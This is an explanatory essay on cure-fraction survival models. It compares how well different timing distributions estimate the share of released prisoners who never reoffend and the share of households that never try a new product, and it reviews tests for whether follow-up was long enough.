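Schmidt and Witte discarded 130 of their 9,457 records, mostly because the person had not left prison in the year in question. They also dropped 4,709 that lacked information they wanted for later models, usually about alcohol or drug use. That left 4,618 people, about half the cohort, who may not be typical of the rest. They drew 1,540 of these at random to fit the models and kept the other 3,078 as a validation sample to check the predictions. Of the 1,540, 36.6% returned to prison during the follow-up of 70 to 81 months.

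| Timing distribution | G(t) | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−λt) | Constant |
| Weibull | 1 − e^(−(λt)^a) | Rises throughout or falls throughout |
| Lognormal | Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | Rises, then falls |
| Loglogistic | (λt)^a / (1 + (λt)^a) | Rises, then falls (if a is above 1) |
| LaGuerre | Density is e^(−λt) times a quadratic in t | Flexible |

The lognormal assumes that the logarithm of the return time is normally distributed, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The LaGuerre distribution is used to approximate curves of unknown shape and is not based on a theory of behaviour. With enough polynomial terms, it can approximate any distribution of event times as closely as desired.

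Without a share who never return, none of the five distributions fitted well. All of them predicted too many returns in the first few months and too few between about one and three years after release, and all except the LaGuerre predicted too many at the end of the record. To see why, suppose that 22.5% of a hypothetical cohort return to prison within two years and 36.9% within six. If everyone eventually returns, a lognormal curve can pass through both points only if return times are extremely spread out, with a median of 14 years. With that much spread, 7% of the cohort would return within four months. If only 45% ever return, a lognormal with a median of two years for that group passes through the same points, and only 3% of the cohort would return within four months.

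Schmidt and Witte judged the predictions by the largest gap in any month between the predicted and actual cumulative shares in the validation sample. They also reported each model's log-likelihood in the estimation sample, which is less negative when the model fits better.

| Timing distribution | Largest gap, no never share | Largest gap, with never share | Log-likelihood, no never share | Log-likelihood, with never share |
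|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | .079 | .024 | −3431 | −3358 |
| Weibull | .049 | .017 | −3405 | −3346 |
| Lognormal | .037 | .005 | −3370 | −3342 |
| Loglogistic | .040 | .011 | −3390 | −3341 |
| LaGuerre | .020 | .021 | −3356 | −3349 |

The four simple distributions all improve greatly when the model includes a share of people who never reoffend. Even the exponential, which has two parameters once that share is included, does about as well as the three-parameter LaGuerre without it. The lognormal and loglogistic fit best, and Schmidt and Witte saw little reason to prefer either. Adding the share to the LaGuerre improves the likelihood but not the predictions.

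Schmidt and Witte describe the lognormal's gain in log-likelihood from adding a never share as approximately 50, but their printed values differ by 28. The printed gain for the loglogistic is about 50, so they probably swapped the two distributions' values in the column without a never share. Elsewhere in the paper, they give one model a log-likelihood of −3265 and another −3256, but a later report by Chung, Schmidt and Witte, *Improving Predictions of Offender Recidivism and Patterns of Offender Crime*, reverses the two values. The conclusion holds either way, since a difference of 28 already makes the record more than a trillion times as probable under the better model.

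The gaps in the validation sample are weaker evidence than they look. The shares returning by the end of follow-up would typically differ by about .015 between two random samples of these sizes through chance alone. The lognormal's gap of .005 is therefore partly luck, and the ranking of the split models rests mainly on the likelihoods. Chung and colleagues acknowledged that the estimation and validation samples differed only because of the random division. Both samples also cover the same six years or so after release, so a model can predict the second sample almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about year ten.

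### What the curves imply after the record ends

With a lognormal timing distribution, Schmidt and Witte estimated that 45% of the people released would eventually return. By the end of follow-up, 36.6% had done so. By that estimate, about four-fifths of all eventual returns had already happened, about eight more people per 100 released would return later, and someone still free had an 87% chance of never returning.

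Models that assume everyone eventually returns to prison differ widely in the pace of return they predict. Schmidt and Witte calculated that the share who had returned by 25 years would be 0.94 under the exponential distribution, 0.89 under the Weibull, 0.78 under both the lognormal and the loglogistic, and 0.52 under the LaGuerre.

The exponential figure seems too high for this cohort. If the hazard is constant and 36.6% of people return within six years, about 85% return within 25. Even if the fitted curve had overshot the six-year share by the full gap of .079, it would reach only about 92% at 25 years. A rate of 0.94 would suit Schmidt and Witte's second cohort, which left prison in 1979–80 and returned faster, so they may have mixed up the two cohorts. The other figures may have the same problem, so their order is safer to rely on than their exact values.

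The LaGuerre and split lognormal models give apparently similar forecasts for year 25, 0.52 and 0.45, even though the LaGuerre has no never share. Without one, the LaGuerre implies that the remaining 48% of the cohort will return to prison after year 25. These people were 29 years old on average at release, according to Chung and colleagues, so nearly half of them would be going back for the first time at around 54 or later, which is hard to believe. The polynomial's coefficients were chosen to match six years of data, and those data do not constrain the curve decades later.

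The LaGuerre result shows that the good fit of the split models does not prove that some people will never return, because a curve that postpones the remaining returns for decades can look much the same over six years. Schmidt and Witte had a better argument for an eventual share near one half. They cited a few studies with very long follow-up, published in 1977 and 1978, which suggested that about half of such a group would eventually fail. These studies make an eventual share of 0.94 implausible, but they are too rough to distinguish 0.45 from 0.55.

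### How far the eventual share moves

Schmidt and Witte reported the eventual share only for the lognormal, but we can use the invented cohort to get an idea of how much the choice of distribution matters. Suppose 1,000 people follow a split lognormal with p = 0.45, a median return time of two years and σ = 1.2. By the end of year six, 369 of them have returned, about the same percentage as in North Carolina. Each of the other simple distributions, with its own estimate of the share who never return, can match the number of returns at two years and at six. The Weibull and loglogistic have an extra parameter, so they can also match the number at one year.

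| Timing distribution | Eventual share | Returns after year six, per 1,000 released |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.39 | 20 |
| Exponential | 0.40 | 35 |
| Lognormal | 0.45 | 81 |
| Loglogistic | 0.46 | 87 |

During the six years, the other curves all stay within about 21 returns per 1,000 of the lognormal. The eventual shares are also fairly close, largely because they all include the 369 people who have already returned. But the forecasts of later returns differ by a factor of more than four. A prison department planning for the next decade would care far more about those forecasts than about the eventual share.

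The likelihood can help to choose among these curves when the sample is large. In the North Carolina data, the exponential's log-likelihood is 16 below the lognormal's, which is strong evidence against the exponential. The Weibull's is 4 below, which is weaker evidence against it. The likelihood does not distinguish the lognormal from the loglogistic, but these two agree closely in the example, so the choice between them matters little.

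The estimated share of people who would eventually return changed much more when Chung and colleagues refitted the split lognormal to the same 1,540 people, letting twelve recorded characteristics shift each person's typical return time. The model still used one eventual share for everybody, which they estimated at 0.81, with a standard error of 0.07. Under this model, 44 of every 100 people released would return after the end of follow-up, instead of eight, and someone still free at that point would have a 30% chance of never returning.

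Allowing for a share that never has the event also improved the fit less. It raised the log-likelihood by only 7.9 in an earlier version of the model with nine variables and by 2.5 in the version with twelve. Differences in risk may have looked like such a share, as they do in Vaupel and Yashin's mixture of high-risk and low-risk convicts.

Chung and colleagues also fitted a model in which the characteristics affected whether a person would ever return but not how soon. Its coefficients imply that someone with average characteristics has a probability of about 0.43 of ever returning. This model has one parameter fewer than the one that gave 0.81, and the data are about 300 times as probable under it. The better of the two models therefore supports an estimate close to Schmidt and Witte's original one, but the estimate clearly depends on the choice of model as well as the data.

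The result was more extreme in the second cohort, which had a shorter follow-up of 46 to 57 months. Every time Chung and colleagues fitted the split lognormal with the expanded sets of variables, the eventual share went to 1, which reduced the model to an ordinary lognormal.

### Testing whether everyone returns

Because the model without a never share is the special case p = 1, a researcher might use the standard likelihood ratio test to choose between it and the split-population model. The test statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. If an extra parameter is unnecessary, the statistic usually follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

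That result assumes that the estimate can fall on either side of the true value, which is impossible when p is 1. In about half of large samples, the estimate then stops at 1 and the statistic is zero, while in the rest the statistic has its usual distribution. The chance of exceeding 3.84 is therefore 2.5% instead of 5%, and the correct 5% threshold is 2.71.

A researcher who ignores the boundary requires too much evidence before concluding that some of the population will never have the event. In a small sample, the proportion of estimates that put the share that will eventually have the event at 1 may not be close to half. Maltz suggested looking for a way to predict this proportion from the height of the likelihood function at the boundary.

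The correction makes no difference to Schmidt and Witte's main result. They noted the boundary problem in a footnote but thought p = 1 was soundly rejected, because they put the statistic at about 100. The printed log-likelihoods give 56, still far above either threshold. The correction matters more for the twelve-variable model, where the statistic is 4.9. If everyone eventually returned, the probability of a value at least that large would be about 2.7% by the usual calculation and about 1.3% by the corrected one.

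The choice of timing distribution affects the test much more than the boundary does. In the North Carolina data, the printed values give a test statistic of 146 for the exponential, 118 for the Weibull, 98 for the loglogistic, 56 for the lognormal and 14 for the LaGuerre. All five reject p = 1, but the evidence weakens greatly as the curve becomes more flexible. Each test assumes that the timing distribution is correct apart from the possible never share, so a large statistic may mean only that the curve had the wrong shape and that estimating p let it fit the data better. The LaGuerre statistic of 14 is therefore a better guide to whether a never share exists than the exponential statistic of 146.

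### Can a researcher avoid choosing a curve?

A researcher can avoid assuming a formula for the curve by using a nonparametric method, which calculates the share returning in each month and adds up the results. In North Carolina, this gives a curve that reaches about 37% and stops at 81 months, because the method cannot continue past the last observation. The abstract of *Predicting Recidivism Using Survival Models* (Schmidt and Witte, 1988), which covers both cohorts, describes purely nonparametric models as of little use.

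Any estimate of p requires an assumption about the hazard after the record ends. If H is the hazard added up over all future time, the share who never have the event is

1 − p = e^(−H).

In the North Carolina estimation sample, the cumulative hazard over follow-up was −ln(0.634), or 0.456. For 45% to reoffend eventually, the lifetime total must be 0.598, which leaves only 0.142 after follow-up. In the invented cohort, the hazard at year six is about 0.2% a month. If it stopped falling and stayed at that level, it would add another 0.142 in about five and a half years.

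A never share can even arise from a formula that contains no parameter for it. Linster and Patterson (1987), in *Probability Models of Recidivism*, expected a released prisoner's risk to rise at first, as opportunities to fail accumulated, and then to decline as resisting them became a habit. They chose a hazard that can follow this pattern:

h(t) = e^c · t^a · e^(bt).

When a is positive and b is negative, the hazard rises and then falls so quickly that its total over all time is finite, so some people never fail. The hazard of an ordinary lognormal also rises and then falls towards zero, but too slowly for the total to be finite, so everyone eventually fails. Two researchers could therefore agree that the hazard rises and falls but disagree about whether some people never fail, because their formulas behave differently long after the last observation.

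In *Semi-Nonparametric Competing Risks Analysis of Recidivism*, Bierens and Carvalho (2007) studied rearrests among people released from prisons in eleven states in 1983 and followed until April 1988. They treated a first arrest for a misdemeanour and a first arrest for a felony as competing events, and kept a Weibull formula for how the hazard of each changes with time. They also gave each person an unobserved factor that multiplies both hazards. They estimated the distribution of this factor with a flexible polynomial, whereas other researchers usually assume a particular distribution.

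The approach removes one arbitrary assumption but leaves two others. The hazard still follows the Weibull formula over time, and the polynomial does not allow for a group whose factor is exactly zero, as it would be for people who are never rearrested. The model therefore implies that everyone will be rearrested eventually, including the 41% in North Carolina, 25% in Texas and 33% in the other nine states who had no new arrest by the end of follow-up. Bierens and Carvalho tested their model and did not reject it when they fitted each state separately. But they tested its predictions of whether an arrest would be for a felony, so the result provides little evidence about arrests after 1988.

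They deliberately left out a share of people who never reoffend. They found the idea appealing for released prisoners, since assuming that everyone will offend again denies that prison can have any effect. But they considered their follow-up of about 60 months too short to estimate that share. They thought that even Schmidt and Witte's 70 to 81 months caused difficulties, and that split models were feasible only with much longer records, such as the 21 years in Escarela and colleagues' 2000 study.

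## Deciding whether the follow-up was long enough

A long record can show whether a shorter one would have been enough. Alper and colleagues extended the federal study of people released in 2005 from five years to nine. The longer record allows a holdout forecast, which is a forecast from the early years checked against the later ones. Three years is a natural place to cut the record because it was the usual limit in older studies.

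### A forecast from three years of arrests

In the first year after release, 43.9% of the cohort had a new arrest. Another 16.2% had their first in the second year and 8.3% in the third, for a total of 68.4%. (These figures differ slightly from those in the five-year study because the longer one leaves out people who died in the later years.)

For yearly counts, the constant-rate model assumes that the same fraction r of the susceptible people who have not been rearrested by the start of a year still have not been by its end. Each year's first rearrests are then r times the previous year's, and their total after three years is p(1 − r³). The maximum likelihood fit to the three figures gives r = 0.416 and p = 0.737. By that estimate, 26.3% of the cohort would never be rearrested, and only 5.3% would be rearrested for the first time after the third year.

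In fact, 5.1% had their first arrest in the fourth year alone. The total reached 79.4% by year six and 83.4% by year nine, so at most 16.6% will never have a new arrest. The forecast was even worse for people who had gone three years without a new arrest. Their predicted chance of ever having one was 17%, but 47% of them had one within the next six years.

Three years of data were enough to reject the constant rate. Under a constant rate, first arrests fall by the same proportion each year, but the second year's total was 37% of the first year's and the third year's was 51% of the second's. In a sample of 67,966 people, that difference is far too large to be chance. The obvious remedy is a more flexible timing distribution. The split Weibull and split lognormal models each have one more parameter, and both can match the three yearly totals exactly.

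The Bureau of Justice Statistics followed a second cohort, released in 24 states in 2008, for ten years. Of this cohort, 42.9% had a new arrest within one year, 58.0% within two and 66.2% within three. The table gives forecasts calculated from the published percentages for each cohort's first three years.

| Model fitted to years 1–3 | 2005 cohort: eventual share | 2005 cohort: arrested by year 9 | 2008 cohort: eventual share | 2008 cohort: arrested by year 10 |
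|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, with never share | 74% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| Weibull, with never share | 80% | 79% | 81% | 80% |
| Lognormal, with never share | 90% | 83% | 94% | 84% |
| Lognormal, no never share | 100% | 87% | 100% | 86% |
| Observed | | 83% | | 82% |

The constant-rate model underestimated new arrests in both cohorts. It estimated that 71.2% of the 2008 cohort would ever have a new arrest, but the cohort reached that figure at the end of year four. Even a lognormal model that assumes everyone is eventually arrested again came closer. The split lognormal did best, although its almost exact forecast for the 2005 cohort was partly luck, since its forecast for the 2008 cohort was two percentage points too high.

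At year three, there was no reason to prefer the lognormal to the split Weibull. It fitted the three yearly figures no better, yet the two models' estimates of the eventual share for the 2005 cohort differ by ten percentage points. Exact dates would have helped to choose between them, but their predictions differ mostly for the years after year three.

### Refitting as the record grows

A researcher without a later record can run a similar check by shortening the existing one. They fit the model to the first three years, then the first four, and so on, and see whether the estimated eventual share stabilizes. The constant-rate model gives the following estimates for the 2005 cohort.

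| Years of data used | Estimated eventual share | Share with a new arrest one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| 6 | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| 7 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| 9 | 83.8% | |

From the fourth year on, every estimate of the share of the cohort that would ever be arrested was exceeded by the actual share within twelve months. The last estimate, 83.8%, would very likely have been exceeded within a year too, because it allows for only 0.4% of the cohort to have a first arrest after year nine, and 1.0% had one during year nine alone.

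If the model is right, the estimates will scatter around one value, and the scatter will shrink as the follow-up gets longer. A steady drift means the curve has the wrong shape. In a small study, random variation can hide the drift, so the check works best on large cohorts.

A stable estimate suggests that the follow-up was long enough but doesn't prove it. The split lognormal's estimate for the 2005 cohort is about 90% with either three or nine years of data, but for the 2008 cohort it falls from 94% with three years to about 88% with ten.

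### Longer records

Kurlychek, Bushway and Brame (2012), in *Long-Term Crime Desistance and Recidivism Patterns*, used 18 years of follow-up on people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey, to choose between two accounts of how people stop offending. Either a person quits and their rate of offending drops to zero at once, or the rate declines gradually to zero or close to it. These accounts correspond to different timing distributions, so the researchers fitted several and compared them.

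They concluded that some people had already stopped offending when follow-up began, which fits the first account. The model that fitted best overall had three parameters and allowed the risk of reoffending to reach a turning point and then decline for a long time. That seems to favour gradual change among those still active. But a simpler model with two groups fitted almost as well overall, and better in the later years. In that model, the risk declines because the mix of people still free changes, as in the invented cohort.

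Fit in the later years should get extra weight because the never share depends on what happens at the end of the record. Most events happen early, so a model's overall fit mainly reflects how well it matches the first few years. A model that fits slightly worse overall but better in the later years may well give a better estimate of the never share. But few events happen late, so the two-group model's advantage rests on less data.

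As with the constant-rate model, the people who seem to have stopped offending before follow-up began may instead have stopped soon afterwards. Eighteen years of data make it much clearer that a large group does not reoffend, but not when its members stopped.

Estimates can still depend a good deal on extrapolation after seven years of follow-up, as results from a younger group show. In *Recidivism in a Sample of Serious Adolescent Offenders*, Brame, Mulvey, Schubert and colleagues (2018) searched court and arrest records for participants in the Pathways to Desistance study, all of whom had committed serious offences as adolescents. Between 75% and 80% had reoffended within seven years. Extrapolated long-term rates ranged from 79% to 89%, so the estimated share who will never reoffend ranged from 11% to 21%.

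The split exponential and the split Weibull both gave the lower figure, and their fits did not differ significantly (χ² = 2.57, one degree of freedom). Brame, Mulvey and colleagues concluded that the exponential was sufficient. It may be sufficient for describing the seven years, but two curves with similarly thin tails can agree and both be wrong about later years. In the 2005 federal cohort, the constant-rate estimate from seven years of data no longer held by year eight.

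Rarer offences need longer follow-up still. *Sex Offender Recidivism*, a review of more than 70 years of research, describes how researchers adopted survival analysis to deal with unequal follow-up and with people wrongly counted as non-recidivists. Those methods use everyone's time at risk well, but they cannot supply data on events that happen after the longest record ends. With a constant hazard λ, 99% of eventual events happen within 4.6/λ. That is 14 years if λ is 0.32 a year, the rate in the invented cohort, but 92 years if it is 0.05. If an offence is rare because people commit it at long intervals, no feasible study will last long enough to estimate directly the share who will never reoffend.

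### What a flat stretch can show

Researchers often judge by eye whether follow-up was long enough, checking whether the Kaplan–Meier curve ends in a long flat stretch with many people still under observation. The curve estimates the share of people who remain event-free over time, allowing for unequal follow-up. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, warn that this judgement is often ambiguous and can lead researchers to overestimate the share who will never have the event.

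A flat stretch may prove little. Suppose 30 of 100 people return to prison and then nobody does for a year. If the other 70 each had a hazard of 4.3% a year, we would expect three returns in that year, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The flat year is therefore just about compatible with that hazard, at which 58% of the 70 would return within twenty years.

Flat stretches are also more common in small samples. In the 2005 cohort, 1.0% of people had their first new arrest in year nine. A random sample of 100 from that cohort would have a 37% chance of including none of them, and about a 10% chance of including no one first arrested in year eight or nine. A researcher with such a sample might conclude that first arrests had stopped, even though about 4,000 people in the full cohort had theirs in year nine.

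A flat stretch is useful only if it is long compared with the time the remaining susceptible people would take to have the event. That time is unknown, and those people are probably the slowest.

### The Maller–Zhou test

Maller and Zhou turned the visual check into a formal test in the early 1990s. Its null hypothesis is that follow-up was too short, so a small p-value is evidence that it was long enough. Yuen and Musta give the calculation, which needs only the time of the last event, the end of the record and a count.

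Suppose 100 people are followed for 60 months and the last return to prison is in month 48. The final gap is 12 months. The test steps back another 12 months from the last return and counts the returns between months 36 and 48. If there are N of them in a sample of n people, the estimated p-value is

(1 − N/n)ⁿ.

This approximates the chance of a gap this long if returns were still possible at the end of the record. With three returns in the window, it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 0.048, and the researcher concludes at the 5% level that follow-up was long enough. If one of those three people had returned outside the window, it would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13, and the researcher could not draw that conclusion.

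The test takes more late returns as stronger evidence that returns are over, because a gap with no returns is more surprising after a busy period than after a quiet one. But events usually thin out gradually, so the rate in the window before the last event is higher than the rate at the end of the record. The test therefore overstates how surprising an ordinary gap is and finds follow-up sufficient too often.

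Longer follow-up can also reverse the result. If follow-up continues to month 72 and one person returns in month 70, the gap shrinks to two months. The new window runs from month 68 to month 70 and contains only that return, so the p-value rises to 0.37.

Maller and Zhou knew that their test could exceed its stated error rate, and they and others proposed modifications, but these have not solved the problem. In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023) found in simulations that the error rate of Maller and Zhou's 1996 version was well above the stated rate, especially with longer follow-up.

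### What newer tests changed

Xie and colleagues reversed the null hypothesis, so that follow-up is assumed sufficient unless there is evidence against it. Their test compares two estimates of the eventual share. One is the share that has had the event by the end of the record, and the other adds an extrapolation to it. A large difference between them is evidence that follow-up was too short.

In the 2005 cohort, first arrests fell from 11.0% of the cohort in years four to six to 4.0% in years seven to nine, a ratio of 0.36. If that ratio held for every later three-year period, another 2.3% would have a first arrest, bringing the eventual share to 85.7%. The same extrapolation from the end of year three, using arrests in years two and three, gives 77.1%. That is nearly nine points above the share arrested by then, so a researcher would have rightly concluded that three years was too short.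 But the estimate was still too low, because arrests fell more slowly than the extrapolation assumed.

Reversing the null hypothesis also changes which mistake the test guards against. Yuen and Musta consider it safer to take insufficient follow-up as the null hypothesis when there is real doubt, since wrongly assuming that the record is long enough leads to wrong conclusions about the never share. Low power makes this mistake more likely when the null hypothesis is sufficient follow-up. In one setting that Xie and colleagues simulated, with a never share of 30%, their test detected insufficient follow-up only 13% of the time with 400 people, but 94% of the time with 1,800.

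The strict condition requires follow-up to outlast every susceptible unit's event. Exponential, Weibull and lognormal distributions have no latest possible event time, so under them no study is ever long enough. Yuen and Musta replaced this condition with "practically" sufficient follow-up, meaning that only a small share of the susceptible group's events, such as less than 1%, would happen after the end of the record.

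Their test assumes that events do not become more frequent again late in the record or after it ends. The researcher must also name a time τ after which an event is almost impossible. If at least 1% of all eventual events are still to come between the end of follow-up and τ, the event rate when follow-up ends must be at least some minimum. Follow-up is judged sufficient when the observed rate is clearly below that minimum.

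Suppose that first arrests in the 2005 cohort are practically impossible more than 30 years after release. The minimum rate is then about 1% of 83.4% spread over 21 years, or 0.04% of the cohort a year. The actual rate in year nine was about 1.0%, 25 times higher, so nine years of follow-up is far too short to pass the test. In simulations, the new test generally kept closer to its stated error rate than the older ones did, but all the methods performed very poorly when few units were susceptible and many were censored.

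In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) estimate how much longer a researcher should wait when a record fails such a test. They fit a split-population model and find the time at which only a chosen small share of the susceptible group would still be event-free. They also test whether the event-free share at the end of the record is above the model's estimate of the never share.

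The reliability of the answer depends on how well the fitted curve describes later arrests. When the models are fitted to the first three years of the 2005 cohort, 99% of eventual first arrests would occur within about 5 years under the constant rate, 9 years under the Weibull and 35 years under the lognormal. A department that relied on the constant rate would have ended its study in the sixth year, even though 2.3% of the cohort had a first arrest that year. Silva-Resende and colleagues state that their framework uses the model to project beyond the data and that the theory behind their test assumes the model is correct.

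No test can rule out events later than any in the record. Like any estimate of the eventual share, a test depends on an assumption about what happens after the record ends. This may be a specific formula for the timing of events, a restriction on how the tail of the distribution declines, or the researcher's judgement of when events become impossible. For released prisoners, knowledge about ageing helps with that judgement. Alper and colleagues found that 43% of people aged 60 or older at release were arrested again within nine years, about half the rate for the whole cohort.

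### When one group needs longer than another

Follow-up can be long enough for the whole sample but too short for a group within it. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, illustrate this with two equally large susceptible groups that have constant hazards of 1 and 2. They end the study at time 3, but 2.6% of the pooled events are still to come then, so the whole sample fails the 1% standard too and the example does not work as printed. It works if the study ends at time 4, when 0.9% of the pooled events remain, which meets the standard, but 1.8% of the slower group's events remain, which does not.

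They considered requiring each group to pass its own test, which is valid but very conservative because the chance that all groups pass falls as the number of groups rises. They therefore proposed choosing the group for which sufficient follow-up seems least likely and basing the decision on that group alone.

In the 2008 cohort, the length of follow-up affects the comparison between groups. Among people with four or fewer earlier arrests, 56.9% had a new arrest within five years and 67.2% within ten. Among those with ten or more, the figures were 84.2% and 89.0%. The first group was rearrested more slowly, with 15% of its ten-year total coming after year five, compared with 5% in the second. A study that stopped at five years and assumed that everyone without a new arrest would never reoffend would find a gap of 27 percentage points between the groups' shares who would never reoffend. With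 five more years of records, the gap falls to 22.

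## Telling never-buyers from slow buyers

A household that has gone a year without trying a new brand of juice may have no interest in it, or may buy juice too rarely to have tried it yet. In Fourt and Woodlock's 1960 model, first purchases slow after a launch because only some households will ever buy. In a rival model, there is no such ceiling, and first purchases slow because some households take longer to buy than others. Marketing researchers have compared the two models on dozens of launches and have mostly decided against including a share of never-buyers, although criminologists had found the equivalent share very useful.

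### Two explanations of the same slowdown

In continuous time, Fourt and Woodlock's model is the split exponential that Maltz and McCleary fitted to parolees:

F(t) = p · (1 − e^(−λt)).

The exponential-gamma model instead gives every household its own constant rate λ of making a first purchase. A household with rate λ has still not bought by time t with probability e^(−λt). The rates vary across households by a gamma distribution, whose density is a^r λ^(r−1) e^(−aλ) / Γ(r), where the gamma function Γ(r) makes the total probability equal one. Multiplying this density by e^(−λt) only changes a to a + t in the exponent, so the average over all households is (a/(a + t))^r, and

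F(t) = 1 − (a/(a + t))^r.

The average rate is r/a. For a given average, a smaller r means that rates vary more between households, with many close to zero and a few high ones. The quick buyers leave the pool first, so the hazard of the remaining households falls as r/(a + t). F(t) keeps rising towards one, but more and more slowly.

With r = 0.1 and a = 5 weeks, the exponential-gamma curve reaches 16.7% at week 26 and 21.6% at week 52. A split exponential through the same two points has a ceiling of 23.7%. A third model combines the two explanations by multiplying the exponential-gamma curve by p, the share who eventually buy. With p = 0.5, it passes through both points when r = 0.28 and a = 8.1 weeks.

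| Week | Exponential-gamma, no never share | Exponential-gamma, 50% never share | Exponential, 76% never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| 13 | 12.0% | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| 26 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 52 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 104 | 26.5% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
| 520 | 37.2% | 34.6% | 23.7% |

Weekly data could probably rule out one of the two simple formulas. In a panel of 1,500 households, the exponential-gamma predicts 86 first purchases by week 4 and the split exponential predicts 61. But the exponential-gamma curves with never shares of zero and 50% differ by at most six households during the first year, which is less than chance variation. A year of data can therefore hardly distinguish these two shares once the model lets households buy at different rates.

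A gamma distribution with a small r already includes households that will almost never buy. With r = 0.1 and a = 5, about 49% of households have a rate below 0.0001 purchases a week, or less than one in 190 years, so each has at most about a 5% chance of buying within ten years. Adding a separate share of never-buyers therefore explains little more of the data, and the estimate of that share can change a lot with hardly any change in fit.

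A model that sets no ceiling on the share of households that eventually buy can therefore still predict that many won't buy in any realistic time. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Two Common Mixture Models for Duration Data*, fitted one such model, the exponential-gamma, to data on a new juice drink. By their estimates, only 67% of households would have tried it after 30 billion weeks, or more than 500 million years.

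### Forecasting one product's first year

The juice, called Kiwi Bubbles to hide the brand, was sold in a limited area for a year while a panel of 1,499 households had its purchases recorded. Eight households had bought it by the end of the first week, 68 by week 13, 101 by week 26 and 139 by week 52. The weekly counts are identical to those of product B in a public dataset of 19 test-marketed products, each followed for 52 weeks.

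The table shows maximum likelihood forecasts for product B and for product C, which had a panel of 566 households and started much faster.

| Product | Weeks of data used | Split exponential forecast for week 52 | Exponential-gamma forecast for week 52 | Households that had bought by week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 13 | 90 | 132 | 139 |
| B | 26 | 115 | 136 | 139 |
| C | 13 | 187 | 278 | 213 |
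| C | 26 | 188 | 228 | 213 |

The split exponential does badly for product B. Fitted at week 13, it puts the ceiling at 90 households, which the panel reached in week 17. Refitted at week 26, it puts the ceiling at 117, which the panel passed in week 30. With the full year of data, the ceiling rises to 152. The federal rearrest records show the same upward drift.

Product C gives a reason not to generalize from product B. At week 13 the exponential-gamma forecast is 31% too high, while the split exponential forecast is 12% too low. By week 26 the exponential-gamma forecast has the smaller error, 7% compared with 12% for the split exponential.

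The model that fits the early weeks better can still forecast worse. Product B's first 13 weeks of data are about twice as probable under the split exponential as under the exponential-gamma, and its first 26 weeks about five times as probable, yet the split exponential gives the worse forecast from both periods. Product C's first 26 weeks are billions of times as probable under the split exponential, which still has the larger error at week 52. Product C had 53 first purchases in its third week alone, a start that neither smooth curve describes well, and here too the overall fit mostly reflects the early events.

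Even the complete year of data for product B doesn't show whether the remaining households are never-buyers or slow buyers. The two models fit the data almost equally well, with the data 1.5 times as probable under the exponential-gamma as under the split exponential. But the split exponential forecasts that 151 households will have tried the juice by the end of a second year and 152 after ten years, while the exponential-gamma forecasts 178 and about 268.

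Fader and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution of rates to product B's first 24 weeks and forecast that 9.6% of households would have tried it by week 52. The actual figure was 9.3%. A lognormal distribution gave 10.7% and a closely related alternative gave 10.6%. Both fitted the first 24 weeks slightly worse than the gamma. One percentage point is 15 households, so the shape of the distribution matters for this product, but less than the choice between a distribution and a ceiling.

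Fader and colleagues found one model, the beta-geometric, that can replace the exponential-gamma with no practical difference. It treats each household as if it tossed its own biased coin once a week and bought when the coin came up heads, with the biases following a beta distribution across households. The two models' forecasts for product B differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point over the year. Fader and colleagues recommend the beta-geometric for explaining the idea to people without statistical training.

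A smooth curve cannot predict some changes in buying. Product R had 21 buyers in a panel of 669 households by week 10 and only 25 by week 23. A split exponential fitted to the data through week 23 puts the eventual number of buyers at 28. Eleven more households bought in the next two weeks, and 64 had bought by the end of the year. The dataset does not record why the jump happened, but three other products in it have a jump at the same time, so a promotion is a plausible cause. The flat stretch before the jump showed how many households would buy under the conditions of those weeks, not the share who would ever buy.

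### The comparison across 19 products

*An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models* (Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski, 1998) tested eight published models on the same 19 products. The data came from BehaviorScan, a commercial service that ran controlled tests in small American cities. Products reached the shops at once, and the service recorded what panel households bought. The researchers fitted each model to the first 13 or 26 weeks of data and checked it against the rest of the year.

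Four of the eight models were versions of the exponential, including the split exponential and the exponential-gamma with and without a never share. The four more complicated models were a Weibull with a never share, a lognormal model with lognormal differences between households, a double exponential, and the Bass model, in which earlier buyers can influence later ones. Hardie and colleagues found that the simple models forecast significantly better. In particular, they found that the flexibility to produce an S-shaped curve, with a slow start followed by faster growth, made forecasts worse. They also found that models that let rates differ between households tended to forecast better than models that didn't.

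The remaining exponential model included both a share of households that never buy and a "stretch" parameter. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, report that the three researchers later dropped it because it could predict that more than 100% of households would try a product.

Wright and Stern reprint the 1998 forecast errors for the three remaining models and add their own results for 12 national launches in New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The figures are average percentage errors in the week 52 forecast, regardless of whether it was too high or too low.

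| Model | Test markets, 13 weeks of data | Test markets, 26 weeks | National launches, 13 weeks | National launches, 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential-gamma | 23% | 12% | 28% | 9% |
| Exponential-gamma with never share | 24% | 12% | 28% | 9% |
| Split exponential | 24% | 18% | 31% | 10% |

The split exponential, the successor to Fourt and Woodlock's model, has a better record than its results for product B suggest. With 13 weeks of test-market data, its average error is one percentage point above the exponential-gamma's. Its clearest failure is in the test markets at week 26, where its error is 18%, one and a half times the exponential-gamma's. That is a large error for a forecast based on half the year's data, which already includes most of the year's buyers.

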